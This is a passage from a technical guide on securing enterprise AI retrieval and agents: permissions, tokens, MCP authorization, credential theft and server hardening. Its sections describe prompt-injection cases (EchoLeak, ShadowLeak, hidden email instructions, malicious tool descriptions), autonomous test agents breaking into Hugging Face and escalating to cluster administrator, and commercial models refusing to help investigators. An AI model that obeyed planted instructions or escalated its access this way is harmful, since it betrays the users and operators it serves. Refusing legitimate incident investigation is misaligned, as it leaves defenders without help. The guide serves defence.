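OpenFGA stores relationships, such as "Ben can view the legal folder" and "the contract is in the legal folder", and follows them each time an application checks whether Ben may see the contract. Deleting the one relationship between Ben and the folder therefore removes his access, from the next check onwards, to every document he could read only through it. This works if the firm manages its permissions in OpenFGA. If they come from SharePoint, another program has to copy each change to OpenFGA, which reintroduces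 the delay.

A firm can combine the two methods. The application uses the copied permissions to narrow the search, then checks the ten chunks it found against the current permissions. OpenFGA recommends this second check for anyone who keeps a local copy. The check removes chunks that Ben has lost access to, but it can't add ones he has just gained access to, so a newly shared document stays hidden from him until the next update. Auth0 FGA, a commercial service based on OpenFGA, shortens the delay for both lost and gained access by streaming each permission change to the local copy.

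### When several people will read the answer

Checking only the permissions of the person who asks isn't enough if someone else will read the result. Bhatt and colleagues, whose clearance rule for fine-tuned models works on the same principle, give the example of an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and includes hidden instructions for the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure, $7 million, in her mailbox and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd in the draft and sends it, revealing the figure to Bob.

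A check of Alice's permissions would have passed because she was allowed to read the revenue figure, and a filter on the answer would have found only a date. Bhatt and colleagues propose that everyone who will receive the text, including anyone copied in, must be allowed to read every document the assistant retrieves for it. If a recipient isn't allowed to read a document, the assistant must ask for Alice's consent or, if it sends mail without her review, leave the document out. For a shared document, the rule covers everyone who can open it.

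The rule makes the assistant less useful. If Bob works for another company, the assistant can draw on little more than public documents and Alice's earlier correspondence with him. Asking Alice for consent restores some usefulness, and she might well notice that something is wrong if the assistant asks to use the Project X accounts in a reply about a meeting. But people who see such requests twenty times a day will start approving them without reading. The assistant also checks permissions only when it writes. If Alice gives a new colleague access to a shared document next month, he can read text that the assistant drew from files he isn't allowed to open.

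### Conclusions, caches and embeddings

Someone can learn a secret from documents they are allowed to read. Suppose Chloe asks what is happening with the Lisbon office. The assistant finds a cancelled cleaning contract, a calendar entry for a meeting with employment lawyers and a notice about returning laptops, and concludes that the firm is closing the office. Chloe has permission to read all three documents and could have reached the same conclusion herself, but the assistant reached it in seconds.

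Sensitivity labels don't solve this. A label such as "Confidential" stays with a file and indicates how other programs should treat it. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot creates have inherited the highest label in the data it used, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). A report on the closure that drew on three unrestricted sources would therefore be unrestricted too. The firm can instead restrict one of the sources or limit each assistant to the sources it needs. For example, an assistant that answers engineering questions wouldn't search the calendars.

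Some retrieval systems also link chunks that mention the same person or company, and follow the links to find more material. A search can then start at a chunk Chloe is allowed to read and reach one she isn't. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every link.

Caches can bypass every check described so far. To save money, an application may store its answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. Ana asks when the Lisbon contract ends, and the application stores the answer. Chloe later asks the same question and gets Ana's answer without a search. To prevent this, the application can store the identifiers of the source documents with each answer and check the new user's permissions on all of them before reusing it. A separate cache for each user is simpler but saves less money.

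An attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding, which Mu and colleagues call embedding inversion. One way is to guess a sentence, embed it with the same model, and adjust the guess until its embedding nearly matches the stolen one. Embeddings therefore need the same access restrictions as the documents they come from, even when a supplier stores them, and the firm should delete them when it deletes the documents. Some systems encrypt embeddings in a way that preserves the distances between them so that the database can still search them, but anyone who steals them can also see which chunks resemble one another. According to the survey, protections of this kind commonly make retrieval slower or less accurate.

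### Planted passages

Read permissions don't protect against false text in the index. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted passage must be similar enough to the expected question for the system to retrieve it, and convincing enough for the model to prefer it to other information. An attacker who can edit the staff wiki might write a page titled "New bank details for the Lisbon supplier". Everyone is allowed to read the wiki, so the page passes every permission check and reaches anyone who asks where to send the payment.

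The application can also filter documents by who can edit them. For questions about payments, it could search only files that the finance department alone can edit, and for questions about leave, only those that the personnel department alone can edit. This excludes the wiki and the invoices inbox, but also some correct and useful pages, so it makes sense only for subjects where a false answer would do serious harm. For other subjects, the assistant can show the source and its last editor next to the answer, though many readers won't look.

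The permissions stored in the index also need protection from changes. Someone who can edit them can give everyone access to every indexed document without changing anything in SharePoint.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault of 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, summarised emails that customers had blocked it from processing. Companies can label an email confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the rule failed for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, because of what Microsoft called a "code issue". Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February.

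In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because Copilot was returning users' own sent mail and drafts to them. Microsoft also said it had since corrected the fault for customers worldwide. TahawulTech reports that a notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which said that patient information had not been exposed.

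The fault was still a failure of access control. The ACL allowed the user to read the email, while the label barred Copilot from reading it, and the software enforced only the ACL. A company might use such a label to keep the terms of a merger out of any text an assistant writes, since a user could paste a summary into a presentation without noticing where the terms came from.

### Testing with planted documents

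Any customer who put a labelled test email in each folder and asked Copilot about all of them would have found the fault. The same method works for ACLs. The tester writes documents that contain invented facts, such as the price of a "Quillfern bracket", and gives each one the permissions of a real document. The price appears nowhere else, so if an answer includes it, the assistant must have retrieved the document.

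The firm's four employees and four documents from the fine-tuning example make 16 pairs, and in six of them the employee may not read the document. The tester uses a test account for each employee and five wordings of each question, which makes 80 questions. The invented fact must never appear in the 30 answers for those six pairs, and it should appear in the other 50. The tester needs those 50 because an index that returned nothing to anybody would pass the other 30. They would also catch a mistake in Microsoft's published sample code, which stores a document's groups as one string but searches them as a list. Group permissions probably wouldn't work for a firm that used the code as printed.

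A test fails if a forbidden passage appears anywhere in the model's input, even if the answer doesn't mention it. The tester should therefore read the retrieval log as well as the answers. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends logging the query, the user's identity, the sources and their versions, and the decision to allow or deny access, with a reason.

Other tests cover the harder cases. The tester asks a question as Ana and repeats it as Chloe to check the cache, requests a draft reply to an outsider, and sends a search with no user identity. To measure the revocation delay, the tester removes an account's access, first on the file and then on the folder, and repeats the question every few minutes until the fact no longer appears in the answer. The whole set of tests can run automatically after every change to the index or the application.

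Planted documents show whether the filter works, but not whether every real chunk has the right permissions. To check the real chunks, a program can compare the stored permissions of 3,000 random chunks with those in SharePoint. If all of them match, the upper limit on the error rate is about one in 1,000, the same as for the clinic's 3,000 clean answers. An index of a million chunks could still have nearly 1,000 with the wrong permissions. Neither test would find the redundancy spreadsheet, because its permissions were wrong in the original folder and the index copied them. To find files like that, someone has to sign in as an ordinary employee and search for words such as "salary" and "redundancy".

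## Giving models and agents their own identities and limited permissions

Permission filters control which documents the engineering firm's assistant can retrieve for Ana. The firm now wants an agent that also acts for her by finding receipts in her mailbox and filing her expense claims. The agent has to log in to the mail server and the expenses system, so the firm has to decide whose login it uses.

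### Shared keys and borrowed logins

The quickest solution is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that the key doesn't prove who is using it, because any person or program that has it can call the API. Keys also tend to give access to everything the API offers, and people leave them in configuration files and logs.

Suppose five of the firm's programs share one key to the expenses system, and somebody uses it to file 300 false claims. The log shows the same key for every request, so nobody can tell which program was responsible. Any restriction on the key applies to all five programs, and cancelling it stops them all, so the firm will probably hesitate while the false claims continue.

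Ana could instead give the agent her password, or run it on her laptop under her own account. The logs would record the agent's actions as Ana's. The agent would have all her permissions, including access to the Lisbon contract, and the firm couldn't shut it out without changing her password. NIST warns that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show later who carried out a transaction, which matters especially for payments and health records.

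The firm should keep any credential out of the model's input, because a model can repeat anything in its input. The application can hold the credential and add it when carrying out the model's tool calls.

### An identity for the agent and a token for the task

A workload identity lets a program prove what it is without a stored password. For company deployments, NIST points to a standard called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). In a typical setup, a small trusted service on each server checks details of the running program, such as which account started it and which software package it came from. If these match an entry that an administrator wrote, the service gives the program a private key and a certificate for a name such as `expense-agent`. The agent's configuration file therefore contains no key that someone could copy. The certificate might last an hour, and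 the service replaces it before it expires.

This identity belongs to the program that runs the model. The mail server can't use it to check which weights or system prompt the program has loaded, so the firm still needs the digest checks described earlier.

The agent also has to show that it is working for Ana. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to read your mail" screens, uses an authorization server that issues access tokens. An extension called token exchange lets the agent present two proofs, one that Ana has signed in and one that it is the expense agent, and receive a token that names both:

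| Field in the token | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Shows whose claims the agent is handling |
| Actor | `expense-agent` | Shows which program is making the request |
| Audience | Expenses system | Stops other servers from accepting the token |
| Scope | Create claims | Limits what the agent can do |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy works |

The agent needs another token for the mail server, with a different audience and scope. Both systems can then log "`expense-agent`, for Ana", and the firm can cut off the agent without affecting Ana or any other program. If the agent passes some of its work to another agent, the next token can list both agents. Of the actors listed, the standard lets servers consider only the current one when deciding on access. The earlier ones are included only as a record.

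Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) to protect against many kinds of token theft. With DPoP, the agent signs each request with a private key that the authorization server has tied to the token, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. A thief who controls the agent's machine may also be able to use the key.

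Expiry also affects how fast the firm can stop an agent. Many servers check a token's signature themselves, without contacting the authorization server, so they keep accepting a token until it expires, even after an administrator has revoked the agent's access. With a 15-minute token, this delay is at most 15 minutes. Checking every request with a central server removes the delay, but then no agent can work when that server is down.

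### What the agent may do for Ana

The agent should be able to do only what Ana may do, what the firm allows this agent to do for anyone, and what the present task needs. If *U*, *A* and *T* are these three sets of permissions, the agent's effective permissions are their overlap:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Suppose Ana presses a button to file her taxi receipts from a trip to Lisbon:

| Action | Ana may | The agent may | The task needs it | Allowed |
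|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's receipts folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Create a claim for Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Charge the claim to the Lisbon project | **No** | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email the claim to the firm's outside bookkeeper | Yes | **No** | Yes | No |
| Read the rest of Ana's mail | Yes | Yes | **No** | No |
| Change the bank account Ana is repaid into | Yes | Yes | **No** | No |

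The firm has to configure its authorization server to calculate this overlap, because token exchange doesn't do so by itself. The mail and expenses systems still have to check Ana's current permissions. The application should use the button Ana pressed to determine which permissions the task needs. If the model chose them after reading her mail, a sentence in an email could cause it to request more.

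Ordinary scopes may also be too coarse. A mail service might offer "read mail" but not "read this folder". NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions. If the mail service doesn't support it, the firm can put a small program between the agent and the mailbox to pass on only the receipts.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI services. An MCP server offers tools such as "create claim", and an MCP client inside the agent's application calls them.

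Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the rules in the revision of 28 July 2026. Authorization is still optional. Its detailed rules cover servers reached over the web, while a server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment. For a web server that follows the rules, the first connection works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the location of its authorization details, usually along with the scopes the request needs.
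2. The client opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser and specifies which MCP server it wants to use. Ana approves the request.
3. The client receives a one-time code, checks where the reply came from if the authorization server has identified itself, and exchanges the code for a token.
4. The client sends the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address.
5. The MCP server checks that the authorization server issued the token for it, and rejects any other.

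The last check matters when an agent uses servers from different suppliers. Suppose Ana's agent also uses a currency converter run by a stranger. If the expenses server accepted tokens meant for the converter, the stranger could file claims with the token Ana's agent had sent him. The rules also forbid an MCP server from passing on a client's token. If the expenses server needs data from the firm's accounting system, it must get a separate token.

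When a token's scope is too narrow for a request, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes required. The client then asks for those scopes plus all the ones it requested before. This saves Ana from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but it works against least privilege because an agent that needs to change her bank details once could keep that permission for the rest of the session. The authorization server can prevent this by granting fewer scopes than the client requests.

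The NSA published its criticism of the November 2025 revision in May. It found that many MCP products had no authentication and that the protocol didn't specify when tokens must expire. The July rules require servers to reject expired tokens, but *Authorization* sets no maximum lifetime, so a company could comply with tokens that last a year. It also leaves how the authorization server works to whoever runs it, so the firm must ensure that the token names the agent as well as Ana.

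An overly broad token can cause harm even if every server checks it correctly. The NSA describes a case in which users gave an MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers store code, blanket access to their accounts. A malicious or compromised tool could read a user's private code and publish it in a public repository. A token limited to one repository would have prevented this.

### Government guidance and NIST's project

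On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance on agents with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in the register. It also recommends that credentials expire when the job ends and that a central service check permissions at every request. The guidance warns that if a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that is no longer valid.

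The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to Ana's whole mailbox would not meet that condition, but one that can read only her receipts and create claims might. The guidance illustrates its advice with invented scenarios and gives no measurements of how well the controls work.

NIST has not finished its own guidance on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST accepted comments on this concept paper until 2 April, and asked how to identify, authorize and audit agents and how to limit prompt injection. The listing for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), mentions more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate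 the methods.

NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) Companies therefore have no NIST standard for agent identity to follow yet. *Back to the Future* recommends starting with existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, but says they will have to evolve.

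Companies that wrote to NIST about agent security in March 2026 largely agreed that agents should have their own identities and limited permissions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Twilio and others as supporting both measures, along with very fast revocation. Okta sells identity services, so its support is not independent evidence that these measures work.

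### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs updates can change any file on a company's computers. An employee from outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A token limited to permissions that both the agent and the employee have would stop this, because the employee isn't allowed to delete the logs.

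The overlap is less help against prompt injection, because the request comes from a session that Ana started. Suppose a stranger emails her a taxi receipt containing an instruction to file a second claim for €900. The model receives Ana's request and the stranger's instruction as one text, and the agent files the claim. The expenses system accepts it because the agent's token is genuine, names Ana and the agent, and has a scope that covers creating claims. The system has no way to check who wrote the instruction.

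Narrow permissions still limit the damage. The expenses system would repay the €900 into Ana's account, so the stranger would gain nothing. If the agent had Ana's full login, the stranger could first tell it to change her bank details.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that researchers at Aim Security sent an email with hidden instructions to someone whose company used Copilot. Copilot retrieved the email as reference material and followed the instructions. It looked up other data it had permission to read and put that data into a web request the sender could observe.

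Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attacks on customers. Stronger authentication wouldn't have helped, because exploiting the flaw didn't require logging in as someone else.

A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent find private data in the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI had fixed it by early August, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

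### What each defence guarantees

Defences against prompt injection differ in what they rule out. For Ana's agent, they compare like this:

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that looks for planted instructions | Nothing, though it stops some attacks | A reworded instruction gets through |
| Separating the reading of mail from the use of tools | Text in an email can't choose which tool runs | A false amount goes into a claim |
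| Confirmation by Ana | The agent files no claim until she approves | She approves without reading |
| No outbound communication | The agent can't send her mail to an outsider | The agent files a false claim inside the firm |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends filters but says that input controls can only "partially mitigate" the risk. An attacker can send as many reworded emails as they like. Filters still help catch crude attacks and alert the firm to attempts.

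The application runs two models so that the one that reads mail cannot use tools. The first receives Ana's request but none of her mail, and writes a plan to get the date and amount from each message in the receipts folder, then create a claim. The second reads the messages but has no tools, and can return only a date and a number. An ordinary program checks the format of what it returns and carries out the plan. The stranger's sentence would fail this check because it is neither a date nor a number. The protection weakens if the second model can also return free text, such as a description of the journey, and another agent later reads that text as part of its instructions.

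This design can't handle a request such as "do what Ben asks in his email", because the actions depend on what the email says. It suits routine jobs like processing expenses better than open-ended ones.

Confirmation has the same weakness as the email assistant's requests for consent, because people stop reading what they approve. NIST compares this with attacks in which a thief who has the victim's password keeps sending login requests to her phone until she approves one. If Ana has ten receipts, the application could show her a single list of the amounts next to the original receipts, which she might actually read. It should build the list from the tool calls rather than the model's summary of them, which an injected instruction could also change. The firm, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples include deleting important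 records and sending data out of the network.

An agent can leak data through prompt injection only if it has access to private data, reads text that an outsider can write, and has a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak without relying on the model to resist the injected instructions. For Ana's agent, the private data and the untrusted text are both in her mailbox, so the firm can't easily remove either. But it can block outbound communication by letting the agent write only to the expenses system.

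Blocking email doesn't remove every way for an agent to send data out. A link or picture in an answer can carry data out when Ana's browser loads it, and so can a calendar invitation or a shared document. Connecting another tool can also restore an ability the firm had removed. The NSA describes an experiment in which a user connected an agent to both a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions that made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless description at first and switched after its second use, so checking it at installation wouldn't have revealed the instructions. The firm therefore has to review an agent's tools as a set, and again whenever one changes.

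### Two thefts of credentials

An attacker who steals a credential doesn't have to trick a model. Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens that connected its sales chatbot, Drift, to customers' sales and support records in Salesforce. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's cloud systems, and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce, which they searched for passwords and cloud keys that would give them access to other systems. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

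Short-lived access tokens would have given only limited protection. A program that works unattended also holds a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens, and a thief who takes both can also get new ones. A refresh token tied to a private key stored elsewhere would have been harder for the thief to use. The authorization server could also replace the refresh token after each use and detect the theft when someone tried to reuse the old one.

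Narrower token permissions would probably have made more difference. A chatbot that records new sales contacts rarely needs to read every support case, and customers often paste passwords into support cases. If the tokens had covered only contact records, the attackers would still have got names and phone numbers, but far fewer credentials for other systems.

The second theft started with LiteLLM, a software package that lets a program call models from many vendors through one interface. A machine that runs it therefore often holds several vendors' API keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The added code collected cloud credentials, login keys and environment variables and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked the versions within hours. Programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day,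 but that figure doesn't measure how many machines lost credentials. The maintainers believe the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that attackers had already compromised.

PyPI can give an approved build program a publishing token that lasts 15 minutes, so a project doesn't have to store a permanent one. Using these tokens would have left LiteLLM's attackers less to steal, though malicious code running in the publishing step could have requested a new token. Narrowing the token's permissions wouldn't have protected LiteLLM, because the attackers only needed permission to publish it.

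The lifetime and scope of their credentials mattered more to the people who installed the altered package. A thief can't use a one-hour cloud credential the next day, but his program can collect a new one if it is still on the machine. A permanent API key works until its owner replaces it. If a key can call only one model and has a spending limit of $50 a day, a thief can't run up more than that in daily charges, whereas an administrator's key might let him create more keys.

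### Inventory, rotation and retirement

A firm can respond to thefts like these only if it knows which programs it has connected and which credentials they hold. The register of agents should therefore list each one's owner, purpose, permissions, credentials and date of last use. The NSA recommends also recording software versions and patches for MCP agents and tools, and regularly scanning the network for unapproved servers.

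The firm also has to compare the register with what is running. Suppose the register lists 40 agents, and last month's logs show 37 identities, of which 34 are in the register. The firm should block the other three and find out who set them up. Six registered agents did nothing all month. Some may run only at the end of the year, but the firm can probably retire the rest.

Rotation means replacing a credential before anyone is known to have stolen it. To rotate a stored key, an administrator creates a new key, installs it in the program, checks that nothing still uses the old one, and then cancels it. A firm that has 400 keys and replaces each every 90 days makes about 1,600 replacements a year, or six to seven every working day. Few firms would keep that up by hand, which is a practical reason to use workload identities that renew automatically. After a theft, the firm cancels the old key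 first, even though the program stops until it has a new one.

Agent identities need an expiry date because people may not notice when an agent is no longer useful. When an employee leaves, her agents may keep running with their permissions intact. The firm can set each identity to expire after, for example, six months unless its owner renews it, and assign a new owner when someone changes jobs. Some agents also create temporary helpers, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises that any permissions an agent passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted them.

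To retire an agent, the firm disables its identity, revokes its refresh tokens and withdraws the approvals that users gave it. The firm also deletes any keys the agent holds at outside suppliers, because disabling its identity inside the firm doesn't cancel them. The agent's name should stay in the register, marked as retired, and no later agent should reuse it. Otherwise the new agent could inherit permissions that somebody forgot to remove, and an investigator reading old logs could confuse the two.

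## Hardening the servers, protecting the weights and detecting intrusion

Separate identities and short-lived tokens limit what an attacker can do with one stolen credential. But a server may hold dozens of credentials, along with the model's weights and users' questions, and an attacker who takes it over can read them all. Hardening a server means removing the programs, permissions and network connections it doesn't need, which makes it harder to take over and less useful to an attacker who succeeds.

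### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers have to open and process datasets uploaded by strangers so that visitors can preview and search them. In July 2026 an intruder broke in through this process. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking skills.

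Each dataset comes with a configuration file that lists where its contents are. The worker, the program that processes datasets, fetched only from approved web addresses, so it blocked the agents' first requests. But this restriction did not cover files on the worker's own machine. The agents uploaded a dataset whose configuration file pointed to the worker's environment variables, and the worker returned the passwords and cloud keys stored there as if they were data.

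Hugging Face's first disclosure described this as a way to run code. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), Hugging Face's later account made clear that no code ran at this stage, so a scanner for malicious programs would probably have found nothing. The agents also found a way in that did run code, by putting a template in Jinja, the language of chat templates, where the configuration should have had a number. The worker then executed the template.

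The worker ran in a container on a cluster, a group of servers that share work under the control of a program called Kubernetes. From there the agents mostly used permissions that Hugging Face had granted:

| What Hugging Face allowed | What the agents did with it | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Containers could ask the cloud provider for their server's credentials | Signed in to the cluster as the server | Blocking such requests from containers |
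| A storage program could create containers anywhere in the cluster, even ones with full access to the server underneath | Took control of a server and spread to eleven | Narrower permissions, and a rule rejecting such containers |
| One request could read an object holding 136 keys | Read all 136 | Separate objects with separate permissions |
| Several clusters shared a credential with administrator rights | Became administrator of two clusters within a second | A limited credential for each cluster |

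noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the creation of the powerful container to 19:53 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday, and the use of the shared credential to 22:43. The agents therefore went from one server to administering whole clusters in less than three hours. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July. Most failed, and Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached internal systems.

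Some restrictions worked. The main production database accepted connections only from listed addresses on a private link, and the agents never reached it. Delinea also counts 84 refused operations against stored credentials and encryption keys. The agents gained permission to change some internal code and proposed a change, but another rule stopped them from altering the scripts that build the company's software.

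According to Hugging Face's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the attackers reached was five datasets that seemed to contain solutions to their test. They also read records of searches. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, and its published software still matched the expected digests. These findings come from the victim, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the detailed account, so both companies had an interest in the damage looking small. However, the account is more credible because it includes so many of Hugging Face's mistakes.

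### Detecting the agents and replacing the credentials

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and its first disclosure, in July, credited the model with flagging the attack. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Hugging Face published eleven days later, gives a fuller account, and Delinea and noze rely on it. In a passage Delinea quotes, Hugging Face admits that the system connected the signals correctly but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to call the engineer on duty. noze instead blames a failure to connect the signals, which doesn't fit that passage. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

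The investigators then had to work out which credentials the agents had taken. Because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, an ordinary search of the recorded traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets that the investigators later recovered by unscrambling it. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found in that first search, the rest would have kept working.

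Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. A firm that plans to use a model in an emergency should therefore test it on realistic attack logs beforehand.

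Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. It also closed the two ways in, blocked containers from requesting their server's credentials, and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a separate post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left code from their test across the servers, and the staff couldn't tell it from hidden malware.

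Hugging Face used one of the stolen keys to sign identity tokens, so the agents could issue valid tokens for themselves. That key was harder to replace than a password. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that replacing a signing key doesn't take effect everywhere at once, because each service keeps its own copy of the list of trusted keys. If a service updates its copy every six hours, an intruder could keep issuing tokens that it accepts for up to six hours after the company removes the old key from the central list, even if ordinary tokens expire after 15 minutes.

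A company can keep a signing key in hardware that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over a program allowed to request any signature can still misuse the key. For this reason, trackr.live recommends a separate program that checks who each token is for and how long it will last before requesting the signature.

### Separating networks, containers and customers

Hugging Face's worker had to read strangers' files, but it didn't need network access to the company's other clusters. An AI company can put the machines that process uploads, the servers that run models and the storage for original weights on separate networks, and let only a few named programs connect them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends this segmentation, along with limits on which internal services a language model can reach. TheWEAK point is then the connecting programs. Hugging Face's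 shared administrator credential belonged to one of them, which the company shut down after the breach.

A minimal container includes only the model server and the software it needs. It has no command shell or download tools, runs without administrator rights, and can't change its own program files. This gives an intruder fewer tools, but most model servers need Python, and an intruder who can run Python can do much of what a shell would allow. Engineers also lose the tools they would normally use to find a fault. The container also shouldn't have passwords in its environment variables.

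The inference software, which loads the weights and answers requests, needs security updates, as loading libraries do. Oligo Security reported in *ShadowMQ* (2025) that several inference programs, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, contained nearly the same flaw because developers had copied code between projects. The programs accepted pickle data over a network connection, so anyone who could reach that connection might run code on the server. An operator can test an update on one server before installing it on the rest, and network separation offers some protection in the meantime.

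Customers who share a model server can also leak information to each other. To save work, inference software often keeps its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If all customers share this store, a competitor can guess the beginning of the clinic's prompt and time the response to see whether the guess was right. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested commercial services and found seven that shared the store between users. A separate store for each customer prevents the leak, but the server has to repeat more calculations.

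### Administrators and copies of the weights

Suppose Halden, the laboratory whose model the clinic uses, has six engineers who can administer the servers that hold its weights. If their access is permanent, a thief needs only one of their logins, at any time. Halden can instead require an engineer who has to repair a server to request administrator rights and state the reason, with the rights expiring after an hour. If each engineer needs two hours a month, the servers are open to administrators for at most 12 hours a month instead of all 730.

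The rule for copying weights should be stricter. One engineer submits a request with the model's digest, the destination and the purpose, and a second approves it from her own account. A program then makes the copy, so neither engineer handles the file. This prevents a single dishonest or deceived employee from taking the weights through this process, though two employees working together still could.

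The rule also has to cover programs. The agents at Hugging Face never asked a person for administrator rights, because they had a program's credential that already included those rights. Halden's model servers must read the weights whenever they start, and nobody can approve each start by hand. Halden can let the servers read only the version in use and give them no permission to write to any other storage.

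Encryption at rest protects data from someone who steals a disk, and encryption in transit protects it from someone who taps a network cable. At Hugging Face, encryption at rest did not protect the 136 keys. As trackr.live explains, the cluster decrypts a stored secret for anyone with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission. Weights have the same problem because the server must decrypt them to use them.

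### How long it takes to steal a model

Egress control limits what data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. Suppose Halden's newest model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. That makes 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which they could leave:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
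|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Compressed model, 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | Under 5 minutes | 3 days and 6 hours |
| One adapter | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |

The cap gives Halden time to notice the theft. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. In that time, a thief limited to one megabit a second could copy 27 gigabytes, or 19% of Halden's full model, which would be of little use without the rest. A thief with enough computing power inside the network could compress the model first and copy out 77% of the smaller version in the same time. The cap barely slows the theft of adapters, prompts and passwords, which are much smaller files.

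The limit has to apply to the whole network. If it applied to each server separately, a thief who controlled ten servers could send a tenth of the model from each and finish in 31 hours. A thief can also avoid attention by staying well below the limit. At a tenth of a megabit a second, sending the full model would take 130 days, and Halden would notice only if it added up the traffic over months.

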